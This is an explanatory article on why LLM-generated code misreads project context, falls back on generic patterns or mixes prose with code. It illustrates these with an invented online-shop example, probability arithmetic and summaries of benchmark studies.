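# Typical failures of LLM-generated code: misread project context, generic implementations, and prose mixed with code

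## The three failures and how to tell them apart

Many programmers now produce code by describing what they want to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large collections of text and source code to predict how a text continues. The code often runs but can still be wrong for the project, and three failures recur. In a context misreading, the code gets a fact about the project wrong. A generic implementation does the job the way most public code does it, which may not be how this project does it. In mixed output, sentences of explanation surround the code, so a program that accepts only code cannot use the result.

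In an invented example, an online shop stores every amount of money as a whole number of cents, in a class named `Money`. When the shop refuses an order, its code raises its own error type, `OrderRejected`, which the checkout page catches and turns into a polite message. Anything the accountants may need later goes through a function named `audit()`. All of this is project context, meaning the existing code, configuration, data, dependencies, conventions and design decisions that new code must fit.

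### From a requirement to a reply

The shop's owners want a new rule that rejects orders above a customer's credit limit and records the rejection. This rule is a requirement, a description of what a system must do for its users, usually without details of how. A programming task is smaller and more technical, and specific enough to give to a model. Here, the task would be to write `check_credit_limit(customer, total)` so that it compares `Money` values, raises `OrderRejected` and logs through `audit()`. In *From Requirements to Code*, Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) found that developers turn requirements into programming tasks by hand before they ask a model for code. In the example, the developer skips that step and sends the requirement unchanged.

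The prompt is the text that reaches the model. It contains the developer's sentence and whatever the software adds, such as standing instructions, pasted code or the earlier conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, turns a prompt into a reply. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or a piece of one. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into the text of the reply.

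The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at a time, counting both the prompt and the reply. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing outside the window affects the answer. So if `Money` isn't in the prompt, a model that gives a single reply has no access to the fact that the shop counts in cents.

A coding agent can inspect the project itself, because it is a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands in a loop. Instead of a final answer, the model may output a request to run a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the work is done. In the shop example, an agent could search for the word "rejected" and open the file that defines `OrderRejected` before writing the function. Bolin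 points out that the main product is then usually the edited code on the user's machine, and the closing message mostly signals that the agent has finished.

Long sessions can fill the context window. Once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so a fact the developer mentioned early on may remain only in condensed form.

### One reply, three failures

Suppose the model answers "Sure, here is the code", and then gives this:

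```python
def check_credit_limit(balance: float, order_total: float, credit_limit: float) -> None:
    if balance + order_total > credit_limit:
        print(f"Order rejected: {order_total:.2f} would exceed the limit")
        raise ValueError("Credit limit exceeded")
```

On its own this is decent Python. A version that fits the shop is no longer, but hardly a line is the same:

```python
def check_credit_limit(customer: Customer, total: Money) -> None:
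    if customer.balance + total > customer.credit_limit:
        audit("order_rejected", customer.id, total)
        raise OrderRejected("credit limit exceeded")
```

| In the reply | In the shop | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `float` amounts | `Money`, in whole cents | 1.10 + 2.20 comes out as 3.3000000000000003, so a customer with a limit of 3.30 loses an order that is exactly on the limit |
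| `ValueError` | `OrderRejected` | The checkout page does not catch the error, and the customer sees a crash |
| `print()` | `audit()` | The message goes to a console and the audit log stays empty |
| "Sure, here is the code" | A file that holds only Python | The file does not parse |

A **context misreading** is generated code that contradicts a fact about the project that the model had in its prompt or could have looked up. The floats in the example would be a context misreading if the developer had pasted the `Money` class above the requirement. **Missing context** means that the model never received the fact its code violates and had no way to look it up. The floats are a case of missing context if the prompt contained only the requirement and no agent was used.

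A **generic implementation** is code that may work on its own but follows common public patterns instead of the project's functions, conventions or design. Two such patterns are raising `ValueError` for an out-of-bounds value, which is very common in Python, and using `print()`, which is the first way most people learn to report anything. A team lead in business software told Ullrich and colleagues that without the project's constraints in the prompt he might get something that "works on its own, but isn't at all useful in our context".

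**Mixed output** is a reply with natural language before, after or inside the code. A bare sentence between two lines of a function counts, but a comment after a `#` doesn't, because Python ignores it. Models often put the code in a code fence, which is a line of three backticks above the code and another below it. The fence marks a block of code in Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chat programs display. But the format varies. *Output Format Biases in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) covers eleven models that translated programs from one language to another, and reports three formats for the source code, some with added natural language and some without.

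One line can fall under two of these headings. `raise ValueError` is generic whatever the prompt contained, but if the prompt named `OrderRejected`, the line is also a context misreading. *ContextCov* (2026) includes a similar example based on a real convention in the code editor VS Code. An agent adds a small function and writes its single parameter in parentheses, as `(event) => {...}`. The code works, but the project's written style guide specifies `event => {...}`, without unnecessary parentheses. The agent may well have picked up the parentheses from public code, where they are common, so the line is generic, and it also contradicts the style guide.

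### What each failure costs

The least harmful outcome is a build error or a crash the first time the code runs, because somebody notices it. This typically happens when the code refers to something that the project does not contain. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with a function named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, where the model instead called `generate_default_schema()`, which did not exist. Such errors can still be hard to fix. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT called `getElement` on a type that has no such function. Several attempted repairs introduced similar errors, and then the original problem returned.

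Code that runs but doesn't fit the project is harder to catch, so it matters how people check generated code. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and check whether it behaves as expected. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Each task in a code benchmark usually pairs a description, which serves as the prompt, with a test suite. HumanEval, a widely used early benchmark, asks for single functions that depend on nothing else. A repository-level benchmark takes its tasks from real projects, where the solution depends on code elsewhere in the project. This is the more common situation. Zhang and colleagues cite a count across 100 popular Java and Python projects in which more than 70% of functions had such dependencies.

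The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's single generated answer passes the tests. *ContextBench* (2026), a repository-level benchmark, reports pass@1 scores between 0.45 and 0.51 for five agents running on GPT-5.

"Right" means only that the tests passed. The model's function passes a test for the shop that sets a balance of 80, an order of 30 and a limit of 100, and expects any error. It would fail a test that expects `OrderRejected`, but somebody has to have written that test. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted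 only 68% of the human-written changes that had already been merged into the projects. Some of the rejected changes had bugs that the tests had missed, and others broke the project's standards or were poor code in some other way. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about the best an agent can do.

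Mixed output is harmless when a person reads the reply and copies out the function. But if a program saves the whole reply as `credit.py` and runs it, the introductory prose causes a syntax error, and a benchmark would record a failure even if the function is correct. Automated systems therefore need code extraction, which separates the program from the rest of the reply before it is saved, compiled or run. The obvious method is to look for the code fence, but *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), a test of code translation, had to allow for replies with missing or nested fences.

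Agents largely avoid mixing prose with code because they write code to files through tool calls and put their explanations in the closing message. They can still write a stray sentence into a file.

### Where was the fact?

Mixed output is easy to see in the response itself. Context misreading and missing context are harder to tell apart because both can produce the same faulty line. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the relevant fact was in the prompt, within the agent's reach, or in neither place when the model wrote the line. This also affects the remedy, since pasting `Money` into the prompt helps a model that never saw it but does little for one that already had it there and used floats anyway.

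*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for misread project context under controlled conditions. Each of its 303 tasks is to repair a bug in an open-source Python project while following one extra rule derived from real code reviews. In one task, the repaired code must raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the rule is that the error message must name the type. One set of tests checks the repair and another checks the rule. With the rule in the prompt, four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first set, but 221 of those broke the rule, which makes them clear examples of misread context.

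GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, broke the rule in 29.5% of its working repairs when the prompt stated it and in 45.4% on the same tasks when the prompt left it out. Stating the rule therefore cut the violation rate by about a third. The exact sizes are uncertain because there was only one run per model and task. An agent that wasn't given the rule could also sometimes have inferred it from the surrounding code, so not every extra violation is purely due to missing context.

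Models can also fail to use information they already have. *ContextBench* recorded which code agents opened in 1,136 tasks and compared it with the code that expert developers had marked as necessary. The agents often opened the right code but didn't use it in the final change. Something similar can happen in a long chat. In a 20-round conversation that Tufano and colleagues examined, ChatGPT said it lacked the details of a file and asked to make assumptions about it. The developer had to point out that ChatGPT had written the file earlier.

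Sometimes a model misses a fact that nobody stated but that could have been inferred. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain et al., 2025) discusses a request to add support for a new file format to the astronomy library astropy. Developers customarily write code both to read and to write a new format, but the models wrote only the reader. Whether this counts as a misreading depends on how much one expects a model to infer from convention.

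The same code can also get a different label depending on the tool that wrote it. Gu and colleagues describe a model that had to complete a test whose name contained `convert_camel_to_snake`. The model used that as the function's name, a sensible guess given what it had, but the rest of the project expected `camel_to_snake`. This error is missing context if the model had only the prompt, but a context misreading if the tool was an agent that could have searched the project.

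Published categories do not always separate misread context from missing context. Zhang and colleagues use the term "project context conflicts" for code that violates facts specific to a project, and they note that the models often lacked those facts. In their baseline set-up, the models received only a function's name, parameters and short description, so many of these conflicts probably come from missing context, even if the code looks like a misreading. Developers' complaints can be unclear in the same way. In the conversations that Tufano and colleagues collected, one developer objected that a component named `PromptDescriptorViewer` "got reimplemented" when the model should have used the existing one. The complaint alone does not show whether the model had the original in its context.

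Some facts are in neither place. A product owner in tax and legal software told Ullrich and colleagues that his company has infrastructure rules that "no model knows". Those rules can at least go into a prompt, but *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a harder case, a rule that people in the business follow and nobody has written into the project. Suppose the shop never rejects an order from a school and telephones the school instead. An agent could read every file, use `Money`, `OrderRejected` and `audit()` correctly, pass all the tests, and still write code that rejects a school's order. Only a person who knows the custom would spot the mistake. The paper proposes storing that person's objection in the project as a test case, along with the rule behind it, so that the next attempt at the same repair fails.

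## Why models misread projects and fall back on common patterns

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities, one for each token:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures text generation as a tree in which each branch is a token and each path from root to tip is a complete text. The shop's credit-limit function could be written along a vast number of paths, few of which include `audit()`. Training makes text that resembles the training data more probable, and the prompt then shifts the probabilities toward the request. When the prompt doesn't determine a choice, the model follows what was common in training and produces a generic implementation. The model can also misread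 context when the prompt contains the relevant fact but that fact shifts the probabilities too little.

Models are at a disadvantage on private projects because most of the code in their training data is public. Gu and colleagues note that many functions in a custom library appear only a few times, which gives a model little to learn from. Models also tend to use older patterns, such as the type annotation `typing.List[int]`, even though Python has accepted `list[int]` since version 3.9. Scarce training data lowers performance even on self-contained problems. Gu and colleagues cite HumanEval scores for Qwen 2.5 Coder of 83% in Python and 27% in D, a much rarer language.

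### An example with two loggers

Suppose the model has to record the rejected order and can use only Python's standard logger or the shop's `audit()`. In this invented example, the odds for `audit()` are 1 to 19 before the model sees any of the shop's files, which is a probability of 0.05. Seeing one file that uses `audit()` multiplies those odds by 10, so they become 10 to 19 and the probability rises to about 0.35. If a second file has the same effect, the odds become 100 to 19 and the probability rises to about 0.84.

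Multiplying odds this way is Bayes' rule. It assumes that the clues are independent, so that the second file provides as much evidence as it would alone. If a programmer had copied one file from the other, the assumption would not hold.

| Files using `audit()` | Odds for `audit()` | Probability | Likeliest option | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.050 | standard logger | 0.003 |
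| 1 | 10 to 19 | 0.345 | standard logger | 0.217 |
| 2 | 100 to 19 | 0.840 | `audit()` | 0.965 |

Software still has to pick one of the two. If it always takes the likeliest option, it writes the standard logger with one file in the prompt and `audit()` with two. A 35% chance turns into never. Alternatively, the software can draw at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At 0.5 it squares them, which takes 0.35 down to about 0.22:

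0.345² / (0.345² + 0.655²) ≈ 0.22

A low temperature therefore makes the output more predictable, but this only helps the project if its own option is already the most probable. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so the calculation also assumes that the choice between the loggers depends on a single token.

At temperature 0, the software is supposed to pick the most likely token every time, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply, but in practice replies sometimes differ. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) reports that about 9% of outcomes on a repository-level benchmark flipped between byte-identical runs.

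### How well the arithmetic describes real models

Experiments outside programming support the general idea. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of flips of a biased coin. The models often started with skewed expectations but then updated them broadly in line with Bayes' rule. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, with the ideal Bayesian predictor on synthetic tasks, and the gap nearly disappeared after three or four examples.

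In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the addition of evidence more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, up to 128 example answers from an invented personality and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. A formula that adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the logarithm of the evidence closely predicted the held-out results (r = 0.98). But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. In the shop, the second file would therefore count for less than 10 to 1.

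*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test with real code. The team built a small web application and asked agents running on two Claude and two GPT models from 2026 to add one function to it. Each task left open a choice between two working implementations, such as sending an ID as a number or as a string. With no relevant examples in the project, all four models made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs.

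The researchers then rewrote existing files to use the less usual option. Agents adopted it 0% of the time when no file for the same kind of data used it, 21% with one such file, 49% with two and 96% with three. This trend fits the logger example, although the averages hide some abrupt jumps. For one naming choice, no agent used the unusual form in more than one of 15 runs until all three files used it, and then every run did. The task text told agents to follow existing conventions, so agents without that instruction might need more examples.

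However, the independence assumption fails badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the project's spelling of field names in 11 of 15 runs when one example was in the file that lists tasks, but in none when two examples were in the neighbouring files. Three examples in files for a different kind of data led to adoption in only 13 of 360 runs. Failure to read those files doesn't fully explain this, because in one set of 45 runs the agent had them in its context every time, and it discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs. In the shop example, seeing `audit()` in the refunds code might do little to make a model use it in a new function in the orders code.

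The origin of the shared defaults is less clear. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, suggest three reasons why code from different models looks alike, though they did not test them: the models learn from overlapping collections of code, they have similar designs, and some problems have few sensible solutions. Zhu and colleagues add that each default in their study was also the most direct way to write the required behaviour, so their experiment can't show whether models chose it because it was common in training or because it was simple.

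### Getting the right code into the prompt

No context window is large enough for the largest projects. Gu and colleagues mention Google repositories with over a billion lines. But size is becoming a less convincing explanation for why models misread ordinary projects. According to *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, a modern agent can hold an entire repository in its window, and most of what it reads is wasted. When the model was told where to make the change, compressed context worked as well as whole files and used a third of the tokens. In 70 cases, an outline of the rest of a file did no better than leaving the rest out.

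Those results depend on someone having found the right place in the code. Many search tools rank files by the words they share with the request, which works poorly if the relevant code uses different words. Gu and colleagues describe a bug in the charting library Chart.js that needed a fix in the bar chart files, but a keyword search returned files about scales and a drawing helper. *Rivet* (2026) uses the term "context utility dilution" for the general problem, in which the selected code looks relevant but lacks the facts that the new code needs. A model given such code is no better off than one given no context, and may be worse off if the code supports the wrong pattern.

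Agents that search for code themselves also have trouble finding the right code. *ContextBench* scored the code that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 retrieved using F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the necessary code and little else. All four scored below 0.45 for blocks of code and below 0.35 for single lines. Some models found more of the necessary code by also opening a lot of irrelevant code. Runs that found more of the necessary code tended to solve more tasks, so the search seems to matter. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues gained at most about three points of pass@1 by adding retrieved snippets to the prompts of six older models.

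### Using what is already there

Earlier research found that models often miss a fact in the middle of a long prompt and do better when it is near the beginning or end. Later work suggests that this pattern is much less general. A review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models are biased towards the beginning and others towards the end, and that the effect can be small in practical retrieval systems. *Mixing Matters* (2026), an exploratory comparison, gave several types of model the same ten documents. All did better when the evidence was at the end, but they differed in how they handled evidence at the beginning.

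The position of the relevant document in a model's context can matter more than the number of documents. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), moving the right document among 20 changed one model's accuracy on 40 questions. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 made hardly any difference as long as the right one came first. Training can remove most of the effect of position. In *LongCrafter* (2026), small models found the right document with near-perfect accuracy in all five positions tested, while the same models trained on other data fell as low as 40%. All of these experiments used ordinary documents, so applying the results to source code requires some extrapolation.

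A longer context can make a model less accurate even if the model retrieves all the relevant information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Stronger models lost less on HumanEval's programming tasks. With blank space as the filler, GPT-4o's score of 68.3% did not change at 15,000 tokens and fell by 3.1 points at 30,000. Gemini lost 11 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000, which looks more like noise than a trend.

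Blank space is about the least distracting filler, and a real prompt is more likely to contain code unrelated to the task. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of such code by placing relevant and misleading pieces at different depths in long prompts. Models often answered questions about the code wrongly even though the correct evidence was present.

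Models also make mistakes when they have all the relevant code. *RepoReasoner* (2026) gave models exactly the code they needed to reason about a repository, and the best one tested, DeepSeek-R1, solved only 69.1% of the tasks on the first attempt. Allowing five attempts improved results by 11.2%, so the right answer was sometimes probable but not the first one the model produced. Missing facts therefore can't explain every failure. A model may be given the `Money` class and still fail to work out what a calculation in another file will do with it.

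### When the prompt contradicts the training

Library functions change after a model's training ends, so they can be used to test whether a model follows new instructions over its old knowledge. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes in Python libraries and asked 11 models, all with training data from before December 2023, to write code that used them. When the prompt included only a short description of the change, 74.64% of the programs used it at least partly. With full documentation, 92.87% did. Among the programs that used the change, the share that ran rose from 42.55% to 66.36%.

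Outdated knowledge does not explain all of these failures. A model given only a description of a new function also lacks context about what inputs the function takes. Even with documentation and instructions to check the result, 195 programs did not use the change. Only 16.4% of these used the old function, while 42.1% left out what the change required.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) created the conflict artificially by telling small Llama 3 models that functions or operators from the models' own solutions were now deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using them. Most of the new solutions still used them. The two larger models followed the prompt more often than the smallest when writing code, but on factual questions, such as those about capital cities, larger models followed it less. The notices were invented, and Python is very unlikely to retire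 its basic operators, so it isn't obvious that a model should follow them.

Models sometimes use a familiar pattern even when the prompt rules it out. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) classifies 36 of 47 broken constraints as this kind of "default bias". All 36 came from two web-design tasks, in which models wrote styling directly into the page although the prompt required separate style files. They failed in 36 of 42 attempts, and rephrasing the constraint made no clear difference. This suggests that models have a few very strong habits, but it is little evidence of how they handle the average instruction.

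Recent agents follow simple written rules well. When every existing file in Zhu and colleagues' application contradicted the desired choice, agents given a rule marked as taking priority wrote working code with that choice in 59 of 60 runs. They did so in 38 runs with only a code example and in none without guidance. In the coin experiment, however, the observed flips outweighed a sentence stating the coin's bias. Formatting rules are also among the easiest to follow, and GPT-5.5 broke the code-review rules in He and colleagues' benchmark far more often.

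A prompt can also contradict itself. Many projects have an instruction file that an agent loads at the start of each session, and the file can go out of date and conflict with the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final messages but still mostly followed the file.

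Xu and Wu attribute this to developers training models to prioritise instructions over tool output, partly so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while the project's code arrives as tool output. To test this explanation, they added one sentence to the user's own instructions giving existing code precedence over documentation, and agreement with the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The result fits their explanation, although a clear order might work whatever caused the original behaviour. It also shows that a model can correctly describe a fact about the project and still write code that contradicts it.

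### Training on chats and preferences

After learning from large collections of text, most models go through further training to become assistants, partly on example conversations. Helpful answers to people who ask for code often include an introduction, a code fence and an explanation, so training on them makes a model likely to use that format. "Sure" can then become a more likely first token than `def`, even when a program will read the output. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) discusses the view that this further training mostly teaches a model which of its existing styles to use.

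In another part of training, people, or models standing in for them, compare replies, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they tend to prefer explanation, the model will explain more. *Show and Tell* (2025) is consistent with this. Without standing instructions, the generated code averaged 2,560 tokens and had near-complete documentation, and adding sample code to the instructions cut the average to 2,036. But the experiment didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it doesn't show where the habit came from.

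The same training could favour typical code. A standard method maximises the reward from the comparisons, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With β as the weight of that penalty, the ideal result is:

P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × exp(reward / β)

We now assume that familiar-looking answers earn slightly more reward, and that this part of the reward is α × log P_old(reply). If two replies are otherwise equally good, their new probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, the same as at a temperature of 0.5, and the probability of `audit()` again drops from 0.35 to 0.22. The assumption could easily be wrong for code, because a reviewer who knows the shop would rate the standard logger lower.

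There is good evidence that this later training often narrows what models write. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* cites a 2025 measurement by Yang and Holtzman in which the number of plausible next steps fell from about 12 to about 1.2. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes a loss of variety when training concentrates on a narrow set of preferred replies, but it lists several methods that counteract this, such as keeping good but rare answers in the training data.

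Preference training can reduce diversity, but there's no good reason to think it always does, because the details of the training matter a great deal. *ECHO* (2026) traces one severe form of collapse to a shift inside the model that the usual preference objective barely penalises. Adding a penalty for the shift prevented the collapse, even with up to three times the original amount of training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that further training can correct both too little variety and too much.

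Low diversity is also different from generic code, because a model's outputs can be uniform and still follow the project's own conventions. Without examples, Zhu and colleagues' agents almost always used the same pattern. When all the project's files used the opposite pattern, the agents followed it just as consistently, again in 359 of 360 runs.

Besides preference training, test-based rewards may also contribute. Gu and colleagues point out that developers also train models on programming tasks by rewarding code that passes tests. These tests usually don't detect whether the code calls the project's helper function or duplicates it, so both versions earn the same reward.

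### How often each cause operates

Neither theory nor these experiments can establish how often any of this happens in ordinary work. The experiments create a conflict on purpose, so Xu and Wu's 90.1% applies only when the instruction file is out of date. They cite a check of 356 public repositories in which 23.0% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed, but most tasks in such a repository may not involve the outdated lines.

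Some failures may not come from missing context at all. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit from instruction files on real repositories and examined four failures that had come close to passing. One agent had built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. Another had identified the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. None of the four lacked a fact that an instruction file could have supplied. Four cases is a very small sample, and selecting near misses probably favours small coding errors over large misunderstandings of the project.

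Several causes can produce the same faulty line of code, so the code alone doesn't show why a model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues inferred four possible causes from the faulty code they collected: poor training data, weak understanding of the request, missing knowledge and limited awareness of the project. In one case, a model read a configuration file with an unsafe function, and they suggest that it learned to do this from bad public code. That is plausible, but they didn't inspect the training data or retrain the model without such code.

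## Benchmark failures classified by their cause

Benchmarks are convenient for counting kinds of failure because they yield a lot of wrong code. Researchers run several models, keep the programs that fail the tests, and sort them into categories, usually by open coding. In this method, two or more people read a first batch of failures and label whatever problems they find. They then merge their labels into a shared list, apply it to the next batch, and keep revising it until they need no new labels.

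The labels depend a good deal on the labelling process. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval's 164 tasks, produced by six models from 2022 and 2023. They measured agreement between labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement on root causes began at 0.37, because the first list lacked several kinds of error, and ended at 0.91. The labelling took about 328 hours of work.

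Wang and colleagues labelled both where each error was and what kind of mistake it was, and errors that match on one label can differ on the other. SantaCoder and CodeGen, two small models, each passed a wrong argument to a function. SantaCoder's program needed the number 26 in place of 97, while CodeGen's needed a new comparison function. Even the "root cause" labels describe only the code. "Missing condition", for example, means that the program lacks a check, and the reason the model left it out remains unknown.

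Researchers also use test results to choose which programs to examine, so they can miss wrong programs that pass. Wang and colleagues read the code and found 19 wrong solutions that had passed every HumanEval test.

### The CoderEval failures

Zhang and colleagues applied open coding to functions that have to fit a real project. Their tasks were the 230 Python problems in *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from 43 open-source projects. The six models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of CodeGen, PanGu-α, DeepSeekCoder, CodeLlama and StarCoder2, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model wrote ten answers per task, for a total of 13,800 programs. Two of the researchers drew up the categories from a tenth of the tasks by comparing the models' code with the projects' own, and three experienced programmers then labelled the rest.

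| The code conflicts with | Type | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task's requirements (43.53%) | Functional | 36.66% | Ignores the time zone that the description mentions |
| | Non-functional | 6.86% | Reads a configuration file with an unsafe function |
| General knowledge (31.91%) | Background | 8.82% | Sets up a storage folder that violates a published standard |
| | Libraries | 2.68% | Uses a framework for asynchronous code in an ordinary cache |
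| | APIs | 20.41% | Passes `year=1` to Python's `timedelta`, which has no such parameter |
| The project's context (24.56%) | Environment | 0.94% | Imports a package that is not installed |
| | Dependencies | 11.26% | Calls a project function that does not exist |
| | Non-code resources | 12.36% | Builds a path to a file that is not there |

A program could have several conflicts, and the percentages are shares of all conflicts, so they do not mean that a quarter of the tasks failed because of project context.

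In the dependency example, PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema()`, which does not exist. The model did not have the project's code, so it could not determine that the real name was `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`.

The resource example is less clear. The function was supposed to download a compressed archive from a given address, unpack it at a given location, and return the path. The generated code ignored the `destination_path` parameter. It made up a path from the current folder, a subfolder called `archive` and the last part of the web address, created a folder there, and tried to open that folder as an archive for writing. Zhang and colleagues count this as a conflict with the project's resources because the path does not exist. But `destination_path` gave the right location, and the description explained its purpose. The model didn't need to know anything about the project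 to avoid this mistake, so "functional requirement" would have been at least as good a label.

The prompts for the labelled programs probably held only a function's signature (its name and parameters) and its docstring (its short description), so few of the dependency conflicts can show a model misreading code that it had. Zhang and colleagues say that they followed CoderEval's setting for these programs. CoderEval supplies the surrounding code as separate data, which a researcher may or may not use. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, worked with programs that came with CoderEval and report that the prompts held only the signature and docstring. Zhang and colleagues' baseline prompts were also limited to these two items, but they belong to a later test of retrieval.

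Tambon and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they kept only the first three of CoderEval's six task levels. These cover functions that need nothing else, Python's standard library or a public library. The other three cover functions that depend on their own class, their own file or other files in the project. They argued that a failure on these tasks might only reflect a lack of information, and that a human programmer with the same description would struggle too. They then labelled a sample of 333 of the remaining 1,997 failing programs, which were generated by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex.

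These results are a useful comparison because no project function was missing from any of the prompts, yet calls to nonexistent objects still made up 9.57% of the labels. In one task, Codex had to turn fragments of file paths into search patterns, and its code left all of the work to `find_path_to_glob`, a function that did not exist. Missing context explains why PanGu-α could not produce the right name in the schema example, but it doesn't fully explain why the model called a function it had no evidence for.

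The most common labels were misinterpretation of the task (20.77%) and a missing corner case (15.27%). Two rarer labels are closer to misread context. In "prompt-biased code" (6.52%), the model treats an example as the whole requirement. One docstring explained a function for polygons using a shape with four corners, and Codex wrote code that works only for four corners. In "non-prompted consideration" (8.15%), the model adds something that nobody requested. Codex was asked to list a program's command-line flags but also sorted them, which made the answer wrong.

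Zhang and colleagues' 24.56% is not a reliable general rate for project-context errors. CoderEval's builders kept only functions with fewer than ten references to surrounding code because they expected every model to fail on harder ones. This probably lowers the share of project-context errors. Zhang and colleagues also did not formally measure agreement between labellers, although they discussed disagreements and one author reviewed all the labels.

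The models were also very weak by current standards. Given only the signature and docstring, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 10.4% of the tasks and the other five solved between 0.04% and 3.04%. Models that fail almost every task make different mistakes from models that fail occasionally. In Wang and colleagues' data, between 7% and 25% of the wrong solutions from the four weaker models contained meaningless code, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced none.

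### When the prompt contains the design

*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave models far more information. It asked them to write 61 Python projects from scratch, all originally created after November 2024. Each prompt contained a description of the requirements and two diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software designs, converted to text. The package diagram lists the modules and the imports between them. The class diagram lists every class with its attributes, methods and method parameters, so a model that gets a method's name wrong has contradicted its prompt.

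The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all from 2024 and 2025. When they wrote one file at a time, they produced on average 83% of the specified components. About 52% of the components ran, and the projects passed 16% of their tests. No model passed as many as 20% of the tests on average with any method. The models could evidently read the list of components, but they were much worse at writing components that worked.

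Li and colleagues conclude that performance falls as projects grow. Their own figures, averaged over the six models, are less tidy:

| Lines of code in the project | Functions that depend on other code | Tests passed, whole project at once | Tests passed, one file at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 500 | 29% | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 63% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 55% | 16.4% | 23.9% |
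| Over 2,000 | 74% | 5.8% | 13.4% |

Models scored lower on projects of 500 to 1,000 lines than on projects twice as long. When they wrote the whole project at once, scores fell as the share of functions that depend on other code (second column) rose, without exception across the four groups. Four groups are too few to prove much, and the last column fits this pattern less well, but the pattern is what one would expect if the hard part is getting pieces of code to work together.

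Without the class diagrams, the pass rate for writing one file at a time fell from about 16% to about 4%. Some of that drop is nearly automatic, because the tests call functions and methods by name and a model without the diagrams has to guess many of the names. When it guesses wrong, the cause is again missing context.

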